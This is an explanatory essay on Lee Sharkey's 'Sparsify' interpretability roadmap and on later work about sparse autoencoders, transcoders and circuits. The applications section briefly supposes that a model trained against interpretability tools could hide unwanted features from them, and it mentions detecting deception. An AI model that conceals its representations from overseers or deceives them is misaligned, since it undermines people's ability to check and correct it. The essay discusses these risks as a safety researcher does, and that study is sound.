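# Lee Sharkey's Sparsify Agenda for Mechanistic Interpretability

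## The ideas behind the April 2024 post

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms that a trained neural network has learned. Engineers don't write these algorithms; they emerge as training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its job well. A person reading those numbers can learn almost nothing about how the network works. This particularly concerns AI safety researchers, because a network can pass every behavioural test people think of and still behave badly in an untested situation.

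On 3 April 2024 Lee Sharkey published a plan to address this in *Sparsify*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (Sharkey, 2024). He was a cofounder and the chief strategy officer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He had previously worked on sparse autoencoders, the plan's main tool, as a research engineer at the company Conjecture, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The post described what he meant to work on over the next two years or more and invited others to join him. His goal was "satisfactory whole-network mechanistic interpretability", meaning an account of an entire network in terms of parts that people can understand, good enough for safety work such as searching a model for signs of deception. He set out five objectives, which led from better tools to those uses. He thought a community of researchers could achieve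 most of them, but a single team could not.

### Features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The network computes activations using learned weights, called parameters, which stay fixed from one input to the next.

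Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one from an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues use a hypothetical pair to explain how a network can work with such neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only car wheels activate both, so a "car" neuron in a later layer can detect them if its threshold is high enough that A or B alone will not activate it.

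The car wheel corresponds to a pattern across neurons. If we picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, the pattern is a direction in that space. Sharkey and most of his colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction that they take to represent one property of the input.

Neurons A and B carry five meanings between them, in a space with room for only two perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied when this happens by training a very small network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented extra ones along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap means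 that an active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active, but rare features seldom occur together, and a threshold can filter out the faint traces.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. The idea that models encode many more features than they have dimensions is still a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. If it is right, individual neurons represent mixtures of features, so researchers have to find the directions that correspond to features before they can interpret the network.

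### Three steps

Sharkey divided interpretability into three steps. The first is mathematical description, in which a researcher breaks the network into unlabelled parts, such as neurons, directions or single weights. The second is semantic description, in which the researcher labels the parts by explaining in words or concepts what they do. The third is validation, in which the researcher uses that explanation to predict the network's behaviour. If the predictions fail, either the labels or the parts are wrong, and the cycle starts again. Software reverse engineers follow the same pattern when they take a compiled program apart, build a model of what it does and check the model against the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) kept the three steps but called them decomposition, description and validation.

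His hypothetical example was a feature for noun gender. Suppose that decomposing a language model yields a direction that someone labels "gender of the noun" after looking at the text that activates it. In French, the choice between *le* and *la* depends on that gender, so if the label is right, ablating the feature (removing it from the activations) should leave the model unable to choose the correct article. Such features seem to exist. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features associated with masculine gender in two language models, Llama 3 and Aya-23, and counts how many languages share each one.

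*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), which Sharkey co-wrote, had already reported a small test of this kind. The feature tested was active almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it reduced the model's prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction, as one would expect if the feature helps the model finish "let's".

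Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a successful ablation proves less than it seems to. They describe a case in which researchers edited a model's activations and changed its answer as predicted, but the edit worked through a route that the model had not used before the intervention. An ablation that changes nothing can also mislead, because the network may use the removed feature but have a backup for its function. A feature's label also needs testing on near misses, such as words that resemble the target without having the property, because almost any label will fit a handful of chosen examples.

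### Accuracy against length

Which parts should a researcher look for? Sharkey answered with a trade-off. Someone who asked how a network works and got a recital of its weights would have a perfectly accurate answer and no use for it. The recital is far too long, and it is not in terms of concepts at all. Any description of a mechanism, whether of an engine or of the solar system, gives up some accuracy to become shorter. Sharkey wanted methods that would improve the best available trade, which he called pushing the Pareto frontier. He judged a method by four criteria:

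- mathematical accuracy: how closely the parts, put back together, reproduce the network's behaviour;
- mathematical length: how many parts there are;
- semantic accuracy: how well predictions based on the account in words turn out;
- semantic length: how many words or concepts that account needs.

Earlier choices of parts each failed at least one of these requirements. Neurons make the semantic description too long, because a polysemantic neuron needs a list of unrelated meanings instead of a single label. Methods that factorise a matrix of activations, such as singular value decomposition, replace neurons with a smaller set of directions that capture most of the variation. Sharkey granted that this arguably shortens the mathematical description. But as normally used, these methods return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. If the layer holds more features than that,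 some directions must still mix several features, and the semantic description stays long.

Sharkey had previously worked on polytopes. Many networks use neurons that output zero below a threshold, so each neuron divides the space of inputs into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes. Inside any one region, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. This description is exact and captures the thresholds that directions leave out. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as Black and colleagues acknowledged. They grouped similar regions into clusters, but clusters do not combine, so a picture of a dog beside a car would need its own cluster, while a description in features could reuse "dog" and "car".

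### The sparse autoencoder

The method that Sharkey thought did best on his criteria was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of features. Take a layer's activations $x$. An encoder computes a list of strengths $c$, one for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction $f_i$ by its strength $c_i$ and adds up the results to get an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used,

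$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i ,$$

where $M$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The dictionary directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller, without reducing the number of active entries.

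Sharkey matched the reconstruction error to mathematical accuracy and the sparsity penalty to mathematical length, since the penalty reduces the number of entries active on any one input. No term in the loss covers semantic length, so he relied on the observation that SAE features seem to have fewer unrelated meanings than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues had measured this by having a language model write a description of each feature, then scoring how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons or the directions from two standard factorisation methods, although the lead shrank to almost nothing in the last layer of the model being studied. The loss has no term for semantic accuracy either, so that criterion depends entirely on the validation step.

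Sharkey admitted that he had no formal reason to expect sparse features to be easy to put into words. He relied on the fact that "it appears to work" and on what he called a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. He said he would support work to examine the assumption but did not plan to do it himself. This gap matters because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee recovering the features a network uses. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which one kind of SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 entries at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

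The saving in mathematical length is easier to see with an example. Storing the activations of a 768-neuron layer at eight bits each takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. If an SAE rebuilds the same activations from 40 features in a dictionary of 16,384, each of those features needs a 14-bit index to identify it (2^14 = 16,384) and another eight bits for its strength. The description then takes 40 × (14 + 8) = 880 bits, about a seventh of the original.

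The 880 bits don't include the dictionary, which is needed to decode them. At eight bits per number, the dictionary would take up about 100 million bits, and the bits saved on each list of activations would add up to that after roughly 19,000 lists. The rebuilt activations are also only approximate. Readers of the post disputed whether any of this amounts to a shorter description of the network.

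Six months after the post, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) did the same calculation for a real case in *Interpretability as Compression*. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each active feature's strength takes $B$ bits, the description needs at most about $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits. For a published SAE on the language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and seven bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. Too much sparsity can also make the description longer. At the extreme, every possible input has its own dictionary entry and only one entry is active at a time, but identifying that entry requires a very long index. The paper gives the total for this extreme on GPT-2 as 13,993 bits. Its formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405.

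They then trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared dictionaries with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest dictionary learned something close to whole digits, the least sparse learned small fragments, and the one with the shortest total description learned pen strokes, which many digits share. This partly provides the justification that the post lacked, though for description length rather than sparsity, and only on a very simple dataset.

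### Mapping the network before choosing a task

Sharkey also thought interpretability researchers should collect and model data before forming hypotheses, a view he called a piece of "science ideology". Some sciences, such as genetics, have moved from testing one hypothesis at a time to collecting very large datasets, modelling their structure by computer and using that structure to form hypotheses. He thought interpretability needed this approach more than most fields because networks are too big and unintuitive for anyone to guess their parts in advance. Networks are also unusually easy to collect data from. He wrote that the new approach would supply hypotheses to test, not replace hypothesis testing.

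His example of the older approach was *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple procedure gives the answer, "Mary": list the names, cross out any that occur twice and output the one that is left. They called the task indirect object identification, and chose it partly because such a procedure exists. Using sentences built from 15 templates, they traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text.

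Sharkey called Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification a solid contribution but doubted its approach. Linguists may see indirect object identification as a single task, but the network may not divide up its work that way. Attention heads at particular positions may not be the network's basic parts, and the study may have missed other parts. (Wang and colleagues did not alter the network's other main type of layer in their experiments.) A different artificial dataset might also have led to different conclusions about which heads do what.

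There is now evidence for that last doubt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compares the circuit with the full model by how much higher each scores the right name than the wrong one. On the original sentences, the circuit's margin is 0.895 times the model's, a fair match. On a variant called DoubleIO, where the right name also occurs twice, the model's margin drops sharply and the circuit's drops much less, so the ratio rises to 1.285. Because the circuit outperforms the full model here, it is not a faithful account of it. The crossing-out procedure should fail on these sentences, since it would cross out both names.

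SAEs suited the order that Sharkey preferred because they can be trained without specifying which features to find. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on general text with no task in mind, and then applied them to indirect object identification. To shift the model's answer towards a different name by a given amount, they had to edit fewer dictionary features than directions from a standard factorisation.

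Sharkey hoped that such a map would reveal the objects that are fundamental to the network. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give some reason to doubt that there is only one such set. They searched GPT-2 for a small subnetwork that could do indirect object identification by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both subnetworks got every answer right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. This supports Sharkey's complaint about studies of a single task, where it is easy to mistake a circuit that works for the only one, but it also counts against his own hope. However, Chen and colleagues compared connections between whole heads and layers, not between learned features, and the two subnetworks might look more alike if they were divided into better parts.

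## The five objectives and how the plan was written

Sharkey gave each objective a window, counted from April 2024. He called the windows high-variance estimates of what a community of researchers might manage.

| Objective | Input | Procedure | Output | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better SAEs | A layer's activations | Fix known faults and cut training costs | Fewer, more accurate features | 0 to 12 months |
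| Decompiled networks | Features from every layer | Train transcoders between layers | A version of the network that computes in features | 2 to 18 months |
| Abstraction | The transcoders' features | Train further SAEs on them | Circuits and shorter descriptions | 3 to 24 months |
| Deep description | The decompiled network | Explain features in terms of one another, repeatedly | An account in words | From 6 months, no end date |
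| Applications | That account | Build tests, edits and predictions | Tools for AI safety | From 6 months, no end date |

The time windows overlap even though the objectives depend on one another. For example, work on decompiled networks would start ten months before the deadline for the SAEs it requires.

### Better sparse autoencoders

SAEs had several known faults in April 2024, and Sharkey ranked the repairs by how much depended on them. More efficient training and quicker ways to choose settings would make the work easier. Finding the features that a network actually uses and measuring their strengths correctly mattered more, because otherwise nobody could be confident in the descriptions. Attention layers mattered most, because researchers could not finish decompiling a network until they could break these layers into satisfactory parts. He also wanted benchmarks, since researchers had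 no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one.

The standard loss doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses what an SAE rebuilds. Sharkey's post previewed a remedy, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) published six weeks later in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In their method, which they call end-to-end training, they fed the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers, with the network's own weights frozen, and trained the SAE to preserve the network's final predictions.

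An SAE trained this way might reach the right predictions by a route that the original network does not take. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version whose loss compares the activations in later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert c \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The KL term measures how much the predictions with the SAE in place, $\hat{y}$, differ from the original predictions, $y$. The middle term is the usual sparsity penalty, with weight $\phi$. The SAE is at layer $l$, and the sum, weighted by $\beta$, compares each later layer's activations when the SAE is in place, $\hat{a}$, to its original activations, $a$. The pure end-to-end version omits the sum.

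They trained all three kinds of SAE on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dictionaries of 46,080 entries. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the model's prediction loss is 3.139.

| Training | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction loss |
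|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve the standard SAE.

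End-to-end training targets almost the same quantity that this comparison measures, so its lead is not surprising. Braun and colleagues replied that performance is the right thing to train for, because an explanation should account for a network's performance. Their other checks are more informative. When a language model labelled the features, those from the version with later layers in its loss scored at least as well as the standard ones. In the pure end-to-end version, activations in later layers strayed far from the originals, and training runs from different random starts found quite different features. Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixed both problems.

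They also found a clear case of the standard SAE wasting features. Activations in layer 10 vary most along one direction, but replacing the values along it with values from other text barely changes the model's predictions, as long as the first position is left alone. The standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction, while the version with later layers had two in the same region.

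The usual sparsity penalty was also flawed. It adds up the strengths of the features, so one feature of strength 1 gets the same penalty as two copies of strength 0.5. Sharkey reported that on artificial data, SAEs trained with this penalty learned too many features, some pointing in exactly the same direction. He proposed raising each strength to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With a power of 0.5, the penalty is still 1 for the single feature but about 1.41 for the two copies. He warned that results on real models might be mixed. A commenter noted that this penalty is extremely steep near zero, so training might eliminate a slightly misaligned feature instead of correcting it. Sharkey promised a separate post on the idea, but his forum profile lists none up to January 2025.

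SAEs also underestimate how strongly features are present. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, illustrated the cause with a single feature whose true strength is 1. If the SAE outputs a strength of $a$, the reconstruction error is $(1-a)^2$ and the sparsity penalty is $\alpha a$. Their sum is smallest at $a = 1 - \alpha/2$, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the SAE outputs 0.9. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the reconstructed activations averaged less than 90% of their original length in every layer but the last. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each feature a scaling factor and retrained the decoder without the sparsity penalty. This cut the reconstruction error by 9% and removed 24% of the damage to the model's predictions. The Sparsify post called this success real but modest.

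Attention was harder. Before an attention head moves information, it scores how much the current position in a text should attend to each earlier one. Several heads can perform one function together, so studying one head alone may be misleading. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey (2024) replaced an attention layer with one that had twice as many heads, and added a penalty for using several heads to link the same two positions. They tested this only on very small models with artificial data. In one model with four heads and five patterns to learn, all four heads contributed to one of the patterns, whereas the replacement used a separate head for each pattern.

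In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained two sparse dictionaries on GPT-2 small, one on the position doing the attending and the other on the positions it could attend to, so that together they reproduced the attention pattern. There are about 69 million ways to combine a feature from each dictionary with one of the layer's 12 heads, but fewer than 0.1% of these combinations were enough to reproduce the pattern accurately. But many of the feature pairs made no sense to the researchers, and the method does not cover what information the heads move. The part of the problem that Sharkey considered essential was therefore still unsolved in July 2024. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) later decomposed attention layers by splitting up their parameters instead, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

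### Decompiled networks

If the SAEs worked, the next job was to connect them. Sharkey called this decompiling the network, extending the comparison with software reverse engineering:

1. Train an end-to-end SAE on every layer, which gives each layer a dictionary of features.
2. Between each pair of adjacent layers, train a transcoder to predict the later layer's feature strengths from the earlier layer's.
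3. Run the network through the chain of transcoders, passing feature strengths from one to the next without going back to neurons.

The transcoders would have their own sparse features, which Sharkey called interaction features. Each would represent a combination of features in one layer that activates a combination in the next. In the French example, "feminine noun" and "an article comes next" might together activate a feature that predicts *la*. A transcoder that is just a matrix can only add the two features' separate contributions. Sharkey tentatively preferred a design like an SAE's, whose thresholds let it respond to the combination.

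Sharkey expected that researchers could read causes from the transcoders' weights without doing experiments. This is true of the decompiled network, but it is true of the original only if both networks compute their answers in the same way. Similar predictions don't ensure that they do, since Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAEs kept the predictions similar while changing the activations considerably. Training the transcoders to match the original's intermediate features makes a match more likely but does not guarantee it.

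Sharkey hoped it would become standard for developers to release a decompiled version with each large model. They have the computing power to make one, and he thought it reasonable for them to bear some of the cost. Auditors would then have a version ready to inspect, and could run the same tests for dangerous knowledge or bias on every model. Regulators might eventually require networks to have particular internal properties, so that developers could show they complied with a rule instead of only managing risks. But auditors would learn about the released model only as far as the decompiled version matched it, and Sharkey did not propose a standard for how close the match should be.

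### Abstraction

Even a decompiled network might have too many parts to describe one by one, so Sharkey suggested using another SAE, a meta-SAE, to group features into circuits. It would take the activations of the transcoder features in all layers, joined into one list, and learn which features tend to be active together. Each entry in its dictionary would be a candidate circuit. Researchers could then train another SAE on the circuits to find groups of circuits, and so on. Each level would give a shorter but less accurate description than the one below.

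The lists might be too long to handle. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers had a dictionary as large as Braun and colleagues', every input to the meta-SAE would contain 552,960 numbers. Sharkey raised this problem and added that other methods might be better at finding sparse combinations of features that are already sparse. Features that are active together also don't necessarily work together. Two unrelated circuits that both handle French text could be active on much the same inputs, so researchers would still need ablations to tell whether a group of features is one circuit.

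### Deep description

Up to this point, the plan yields only unlabelled parts. Researchers had already automated labelling neurons, but Sharkey considered the results shallow because they described a neuron only by the inputs that activate it or the outputs it leads to. A deep description would also cover how a feature depends on other features inside the network. He took his example from *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues' 2021 study of an image classifier. The images that activate certain neurons suggest that they detect curves at a particular angle. The weights leading into those neurons also show that curves facing the opposite way suppress them.

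To automate this, he sketched a procedure with three loops. The layers are numbered from 0, the input, to $L$, the output.

- The forward loop explains features by what activates them. It explains every layer in terms of the input, then every later layer in terms of layer 1, and so on.
- The backward loop explains features by their effects, first on the output and then on progressively earlier layers.
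- The iterative loop repeats the other two $R$ times, so that each round can use the descriptions from the round before.

The forward loop covers each of the $L(L+1)/2$ pairs of layers once, and the backward loop covers the same pairs in the other direction, so $R$ rounds need $R \times L(L+1)$ layer-to-layer explanations. With three layers after the input and two rounds, that makes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. With 12 layers, a single round needs 156, each covering every feature in a layer. At 15,000 features per layer, that is roughly two million feature explanations.

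Sharkey admitted that he had left a lot undefined in the central step, "explain feature X in terms of features Y". It might mean looking at the examples that activate X most strongly, using the weights between Y and X to predict when X will be active, or predicting the effect of an intervention. He did not choose between these, and expected the eventual procedure to look very different. The sketch also has no rule for when to stop or what to do if two explanations of a feature conflict. Because the explanations build on one another, a wrong label in an early layer could lead to wrong labels in many later layers.

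### Applications

Most safety tests check a model's outputs. Sharkey argued that evaluators who understood a model's internals could search for inputs that activate a worrying combination of features, such as those involved in deception, even when the output looks harmless. They could also start from a worrying feature and work back through the earlier features that activate it towards an input. Benchmarks could check whether the right internal activations occur, and developers could use the results to compare alignment methods or find gaps in their training data.

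Because behavioural tests can miss abilities, Sharkey also wanted to predict capabilities from a model's internals. If a model had all the internal representations needed for a type of cyberattack, evaluators could suspect that it would show the ability in some untested situation. This would be a reason to test further but not proof, since the model might still be unable to combine them. Understanding a model should also allow more precise edits. Developers could remove a dangerous skill or someone's personal data, or permit only a short list of capabilities.

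Sharkey was least sure about using interpretability in training. Researchers who found an unwanted feature could penalise the network for having it. But the network might learn to represent the same thing in a form their tools cannot read, leaving them unable to detect a problem they had not fixed. He left open whether any interpretability method would keep working when used this way. He thought experiments could probably answer this before anyone tried it on a highly capable model that might be deceptive.

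### The post as a research plan

In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had withheld its interpretability work for six months because it feared speeding up AI capabilities. The lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and it intended to seek feedback earlier in future.

The Sparsify post gave outsiders plenty to respond to. Sharkey described early results, including modest ones, and named the people who produced them. He explained how the objectives depended on one another, so that a newcomer could see, for example, why decomposing attention was urgent. He gave dates, credited the researchers whose ideas he had used, and invited readers to message him or join a shared discussion channel.

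Sharkey's goal was "satisfactory" interpretability, but he gave no figure for how accurate or how short a description had to be. He also did not say what result would make him give up on SAEs. He acknowledged that better methods might exist and that some deviations from the plan were inevitable. Still, every later objective used features from SAEs, so if SAEs failed, most of the plan would have to change.

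One commenter proposed testing an explanation by substituting it for part of a model and estimating how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the resulting performance. The commenter bet that mild improvements to SAEs would not produce short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the original model's training compute. Reaching that level on even a tiny part of a realistic model would be strong evidence for the plan, and so would showing that SAEs work well on some practical task. The commenter put the chance of full success for this kind of interpretability at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research.

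Sharkey agreed that such demonstrations would be interesting, but thought the accuracy needed would depend on the use. Detecting deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while training against interpretability tools might require explaining nearly all of it. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each use, but the post didn't set any.

On 18 July 2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research published a list of more than 45 project ideas, in no set order and without deadlines. The team had just finished several projects and had more ideas for new ones than it could pursue. Each idea is listed with the name of whoever proposed it, and the team warned that not every member considered every idea a high priority. Half of the ideas concern SAEs and transcoders. The rest include theory, new datasets and attempts to understand a small language model completely.

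Several ideas on the list, such as public benchmarks for SAEs, better sparsity penalties and sparse connections between the transcoders of adjacent layers, come directly from the roadmap's concerns. A researcher can take up any idea on the list without accepting the whole plan, and many would still be worth pursuing if SAEs failed. But the list does not explain how the projects would together make AI safer, and that explanation was the roadmap's main strength.

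Some of the ideas also have a clearer test than anything in the roadmap. Sharkey suggested trying to explain how a small language model predicts the second token of a text from the first. If researchers could not explain this simple case, he wrote, they would have little hope of explaining more complex ones.

The team chose an approach that neither document had proposed. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), by December the team had spent six months on a method for breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activations. It cited practical and theoretical limitations of SAEs, and pointed out that identifying features does not show how the parameters compute them. Sharkey had scheduled almost four more months of work on better SAEs.

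## How the sparse-autoencoder route fared, 2024 to 2026

Two AI safety researchers raised the main objections in the comments under Sharkey's post. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that SAEs worked well enough to build a plan on, and Erik Jenner doubted that they shortened descriptions at all. Much of the research over the next two and a half years bears on one or the other of these objections.

### How much of a model SAEs recover

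Greenblatt was the commenter who made the bet about recovering 75% of a model's training compute. An SAE could not pass his test with low reconstruction error alone, because it can rebuild activations from features that nobody can explain. Besides his 5% estimate, he gave perhaps a 10% chance of full success before AI makes humans obsolete. He would count working out the whole method as success, even if researchers left the interpreting to powerful AI systems.

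Greenblatt also thought that a full explanation of a network could not be much smaller than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model might need a 10-terabyte manual, about as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual a hundredfold, to 100,000 copies, or software might write only the pages that someone requested. Sharkey found this estimate reasonable and suggested that AI systems do most of the work. Greenblatt agreed this was plausible, but wanted people to acknowledge that a "short" description in Sharkey's sense would still be enormous.

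Sharkey conceded that SAEs might not be the ultimate solution, but thought researchers could learn a lot about networks with imperfect tools. He also asked whether any method could pass the 75% test, since Greenblatt's complaint might be about the goal rather than SAEs. Greenblatt saw no clear reason why passing the test would be impossible, but thought it would be very hard for several reasons.

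Lucius Bushnaq, whom Sharkey had thanked for feedback on the post, soon made a rough estimate of the problem's size. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he wrote that inserting one of the best SAEs into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires SAEs in several layers at once, which could make this worse. He thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the rise in prediction loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

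These figures are extrapolations, and they describe the SAEs of 2024. Another researcher replied that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. But the figures are already far below 75% before anyone tries to put the features into words, since they measure only how well SAEs reconstruct activations.

### Whether descriptions get shorter

Jenner saw no meaningful sense in which an SAE gave a shorter description once the dictionary and the reconstruction errors were counted. He added that anyone willing to accept the errors could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

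He pointed to the limiting case of an SAE with so many features that only one is active at a time. If it has one feature for each of a million inputs, a 20-bit index can identify the right feature, since 2^20 is just over a million. That is far fewer than the 880 bits in the earlier example, but the dictionary is now a lookup table with a million entries. For a layer of 768 neurons at eight bits each, it takes up about 6.1 billion bits, as many as the activations it was meant to compress, and the indexes add 20 million more.

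Sharkey replied that researchers need to describe the network together with its dataset. A network in superposition does different computations depending on which features an input contains, so a description of everything it does on a dataset is far longer than its list of weights. He rejected the lookup table because it grows with every new input. A dictionary of reusable features grows more slowly, since a new input often combines features that researchers have already described. He gave a similar answer about the smaller model. If it performed as well as the original, it would presumably do more computation in superposition, so a description of what it did on the data would be about as long as the original's.

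This deals with the lookup table, but Jenner pointed out that the argument depends on three terms Sharkey had not defined: which objects count as "parts", when a part is "active", and how one may "compress" the list of active parts. Different definitions could favour different methods. Sharkey accepted this summary, including the point that SAEs lengthen the description of a network taken by itself. He wanted a formal definition but did not feel he was the right person to provide one.

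Later that year, Ayonrinde and colleagues, with Sharkey among them, supplied definitions for the activations of a single layer. They imagined sending the activations to a friend who must be able to rebuild them to within a fixed error. The message consists of the feature strengths for every input, $z$, and the decoder, which is sent once:

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}} .$$

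The best SAE is the one with the shortest message among those that meet the error limit. An ordinary dictionary is sent only once, so with enough data it adds a negligible amount to the message's length. This doesn't help Jenner's lookup table, because its dictionary has to grow with the data.

A short message can be as unreadable as a compressed computer file, so Ayonrinde and colleagues required "independent additivity", meaning the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without this, a reader would have to learn how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs.

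Splitting features can also improve sparsity but worsen the score on their measure. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE could learn one feature for each property or three features: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". With two features, an average of 0.20 are active per input. With three, the average falls to 0.19 because a single feature covers the inputs with both properties, so a sparsity penalty always favours the split. But sending the two features takes an average of 0.94 bits per input, and sending the three takes 0.95. If A and B instead occurred together in 8% of inputs, the three features would take 0.69 bits, so the split would be worthwhile.

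This partly answers Jenner by giving his three terms a meaning and showing that a sensible SAE beats both the raw activations and the lookup table. However, the SAE in the GPT-2 comparison captured 93% of the variation in the activations, while the alternatives captured all of it. The measure also treats the features themselves as the explanation, so it leaves out the words needed to describe them. It does not cover how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

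### Whether features are basic units

Sharkey had hoped that SAEs would reveal the fundamental units of a network's computation. If they did, SAEs of different sizes should find the same features, and those features should not break down further. He helped to test this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post from August 2024. The roadmap had proposed meta-SAEs for grouping features into circuits. For this test, he and his collaborators trained one on the dictionary directions of another SAE to see whether each direction was a sparse combination of simpler ones.

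Many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features turned out to be compounds of simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025 by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, gave the example of an "Einstein" feature that breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers also moved features from large SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could only replace features it already had, because they represented much the same thing. A small SAE is therefore incomplete, while a large one contains compound features.

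This is tolerable for many uses, since someone looking for mentions of Einstein may want exactly that feature. It is more serious for the roadmap, because the decompiled network, the circuits and the descriptions were all supposed to use the network's own parts, and the choice of dictionary size turned out to determine what those parts were.

### Circuits built from features

Even without a unique set of features, researchers might be able to explain a model's behaviour by tracing how one feature activates another. A small team tried this on GPT-2 small with a published algorithm that estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a prediction. The algorithm multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the prediction loss changes with that strength. It keeps the highest-scoring features in each layer, estimates their effects on one another in a similar way, and subtracts effects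 that pass through other features to avoid counting them twice.

The team examined five prompts. A circuit that explains a prediction should at least end in a feature that favours the predicted word, and the circuits for two of the five prompts did. After "Copyright (C", where the model gave a closing bracket 82% probability, the top feature promoted closing brackets. After "Make America Great", where the model gave "Again" 95%, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general. Even in the two good cases, the earlier features explained little. Of the three strongest influences on each final feature, two had no clear meaning and the third seemed to represent casual exclamations.

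The team tested only five prompts and one algorithm. It used ordinary SAEs rather than the end-to-end SAEs and trained transcoders that Sharkey had proposed, so it did not test a decompiled network. The team suspected that approximating each layer separately caused the trouble, and thought researchers needed features that span layers.

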